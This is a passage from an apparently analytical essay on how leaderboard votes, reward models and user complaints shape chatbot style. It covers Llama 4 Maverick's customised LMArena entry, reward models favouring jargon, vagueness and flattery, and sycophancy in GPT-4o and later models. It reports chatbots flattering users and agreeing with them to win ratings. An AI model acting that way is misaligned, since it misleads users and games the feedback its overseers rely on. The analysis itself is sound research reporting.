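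Caoui's main estimates combine the two summers, so they can't show whether tastes changed between them. No study seems to have followed raters' taste for AI style over months, or compared heavy chatbot users' choices with those of people who rarely use chatbots. This is the largest gap in the evidence on training. The ratings also concern single conversations, so they would largely miss a slow decline in appeal, like that of warm chatbots in the British trial. The 2024 votes include an anonymous identifier for each user, so researchers could at least check whether frequent voters become less fond of emoji or praise.

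### Llama 4 and the competition for votes

In April 2025, Meta's new Llama 4 Maverick took second place on LMArena. Meta had submitted what it called an "experimental chat version", which fell to fifth place with style correction on, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*. LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head comparisons. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), it said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and it changed its rules for developers.

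When the operators added the version that Meta had released to the public, it reportedly ranked 32nd. That figure comes from a social media post reproduced in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*, so it is less reliable than the rest. If it is right, length and formatting explain only a small part of the gap between the two versions. At the time, the correction did not cover emoji or enthusiasm, and the experimental model was among those that dropped when Arena later corrected for them. The versions may also have differed in ways unrelated to style.

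The episode shows that a developer can target voters' taste even while other people ridicule the result. It can do so without training on the votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents developers who tested models privately on the site and reported scores selectively. If a company submits ten equally good variants and chance moves each score by about 10 points, the highest scorer will look roughly 15 points better than it is. If the variants differ in style, the company will also tend to select the one whose style voters like most.

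Correcting for style reduces the reward for this kind of tuning. Other leaderboards have adopted the idea, including the one described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, which controls for length, Markdown and loading time. But the correction changes the published ranking and not the votes, so a company that trains on the raw votes will still teach its model whatever the voters prefer.

### What the reward model makes of the ratings

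A rater's choice influences a chatbot only through the reward model, which may inaccurately predict what the rater liked. To find out how often this happens, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, made pairs of answers that differed mainly in one trait. One answer was longer, vaguer, more flattering, more jargon-heavy or formatted as a list. Human raters judged 100 pairs for each trait, and the researchers compared the majority verdicts with those of four reward models and three chatbots acting as judges.

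The reward models and the people largely agreed on lists and usually preferred them, which is a reason to expect bulleted answers to survive the backlash. On jargon and vagueness, the reward models contradicted the human majority in more than half of the pairs, generally by giving a higher score to the answer with more jargon or vagueness. Averaged across all five traits, the amount of a trait had a slight negative correlation with human preference (−0.12) but a positive one with reward model scores (+0.36).

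Bharadwaj and colleagues traced part of the problem to the preference data used to train these reward models. When only one of two answers contained jargon, the original raters chose the one with jargon 54.4 percent of the time, about as slight a preference as the one Juzek and Ward found for overused words. The reward models seem to have learned a much stronger preference from this data. A trait can therefore spread even if most people dislike it in isolation, because in ordinary data it often accompanies something they like.

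Flattery gave a different result. The human raters split about evenly between flattering and neutral answers, and the reward models favored flattery at a similar rate. The chatbot judges chose the flattering answer in roughly 75 to 85 percent of pairs. The flattery was fairly crude. With only 100 pairs, the human figure could easily be off by 10 percentage points, but it would still be lower than the chatbot judges' figure.

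Developers increasingly use language models instead of human raters because the models are cheaper. A model's ratings don't shift with repeated exposure to AI style or with complaints on social media, so the backlash can affect them only if a developer retrains the model or changes its instructions.

### What developers changed, and changed back

Developers can also act on complaints directly, regardless of the ratings. After the April 2025 update, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems with a model's personality as a reason to block its release. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early. These commitments give a small group of critics more influence than they would have in an average of ratings.

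Anthropic used a simpler method. The system prompt it published for Claude 4 in May 2025 told the model to skip flattery and not to open by calling a question good, great or fascinating. Anthropic probably wouldn't have needed this rule if training hadn't produced the habit. The rule suppresses the habit where the prompt applies, but it isn't evidence that the underlying preference has disappeared from the training data.

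OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, saying it was less effusively agreeable than GPT-4o and used fewer emoji. Users who missed GPT-4o protested immediately. About a week later, OpenAI said it was making GPT-5 warmer, with small touches such as "Good question". That autumn it described GPT-5.1 as "warmer by default and more conversational", in a release note that Caoui quotes. In 2026 the company changed direction again, with an update meant to reduce phrasing that users found "cringe", including unrequested reassurance.

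Complaints clearly influence developers, but some people complain about too much warmth and others about too little. In one early case, complaints may have encouraged flattery. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, says people reacted angrily when ChatGPT's memory feature let them read blunt notes about themselves, such as "has narcissistic tendencies". According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a sycophant because users couldn’t handle the truth about themselves*, he says the notes had to be hidden and that this led to training for "extreme sycophancy". OpenAI's account of the April update doesn't mention this, and it is unclear how much Parakhin knew firsthand about OpenAI's decisions.

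OpenAI has tried to satisfy both sides with settings for warmth, enthusiasm and emoji. Like its earlier fix for the em dash, these settings help people who bother to use them. They could also make the default harder to change. A user who has turned the enthusiasm down no longer has a reason to give it a bad rating. If OpenAI trains the default manner mainly on ratings from people who kept it, those ratings will mostly leave out the people who dislike it, as in the invented example.

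### Traits that escape complaint

All of these changes respond to something people had noticed. Critics could object that this approach merely teaches chatbots to please people in less obvious ways. When a developer suppresses one marker, the preference that produced it can favor a substitute. Juzek and Ward's 2025 experiment gives this some support. They removed the best-known AI words, and people still seemed to lean slightly toward abstracts with more of the other AI words. Such substitution would also help explain why Wikipedia's editors have to keep updating their list of markers.

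Agreement is a more serious case because users may never see it as a fault. Suppose that opening with a compliment adds 0.2 to an answer's reward and agreeing with the user adds 0.4. If the developer then penalizes compliments by 0.5, opening with one lowers the reward by 0.3, and compliments will mostly disappear. Agreement still adds 0.4. Users would find the new model refreshingly plain, but it would agree with them as readily as before.

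Two findings suggest this could happen. Some of OpenAI's testers noticed the tone of the April 2025 update but didn't explicitly flag its sycophancy. In Myra Cheng and colleagues' experiments, agreement raised ratings, while tone made no detectable difference. Removing the cheerful tone might even make agreement more persuasive, because users would lose a clue to the sycophancy, though nobody seems to have tested this.

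The objection is weaker if it means that developers can't find what users overlook. A developer can ask a chatbot to evaluate the same essay twice, first as the user's work and then as a stranger's, and measure how much the assessment changes. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it reported that sycophantic answers had fallen by more than half in its own tests, though such tests may miss subtler cases.

Reward models can also end up favoring a trait less than the people whose choices trained them. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training examples in which the rejected answer displayed an unwanted trait. This made the reward models match people's preferences more often on vagueness and jargon. On sycophancy, disagreement with people rose from 40.6 to 44.4 percent, because the models already favored sycophantic answers less often than people did and the new examples widened that gap. A developer who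 wanted a less agreeable chatbot would consider this an improvement, but its users might not.
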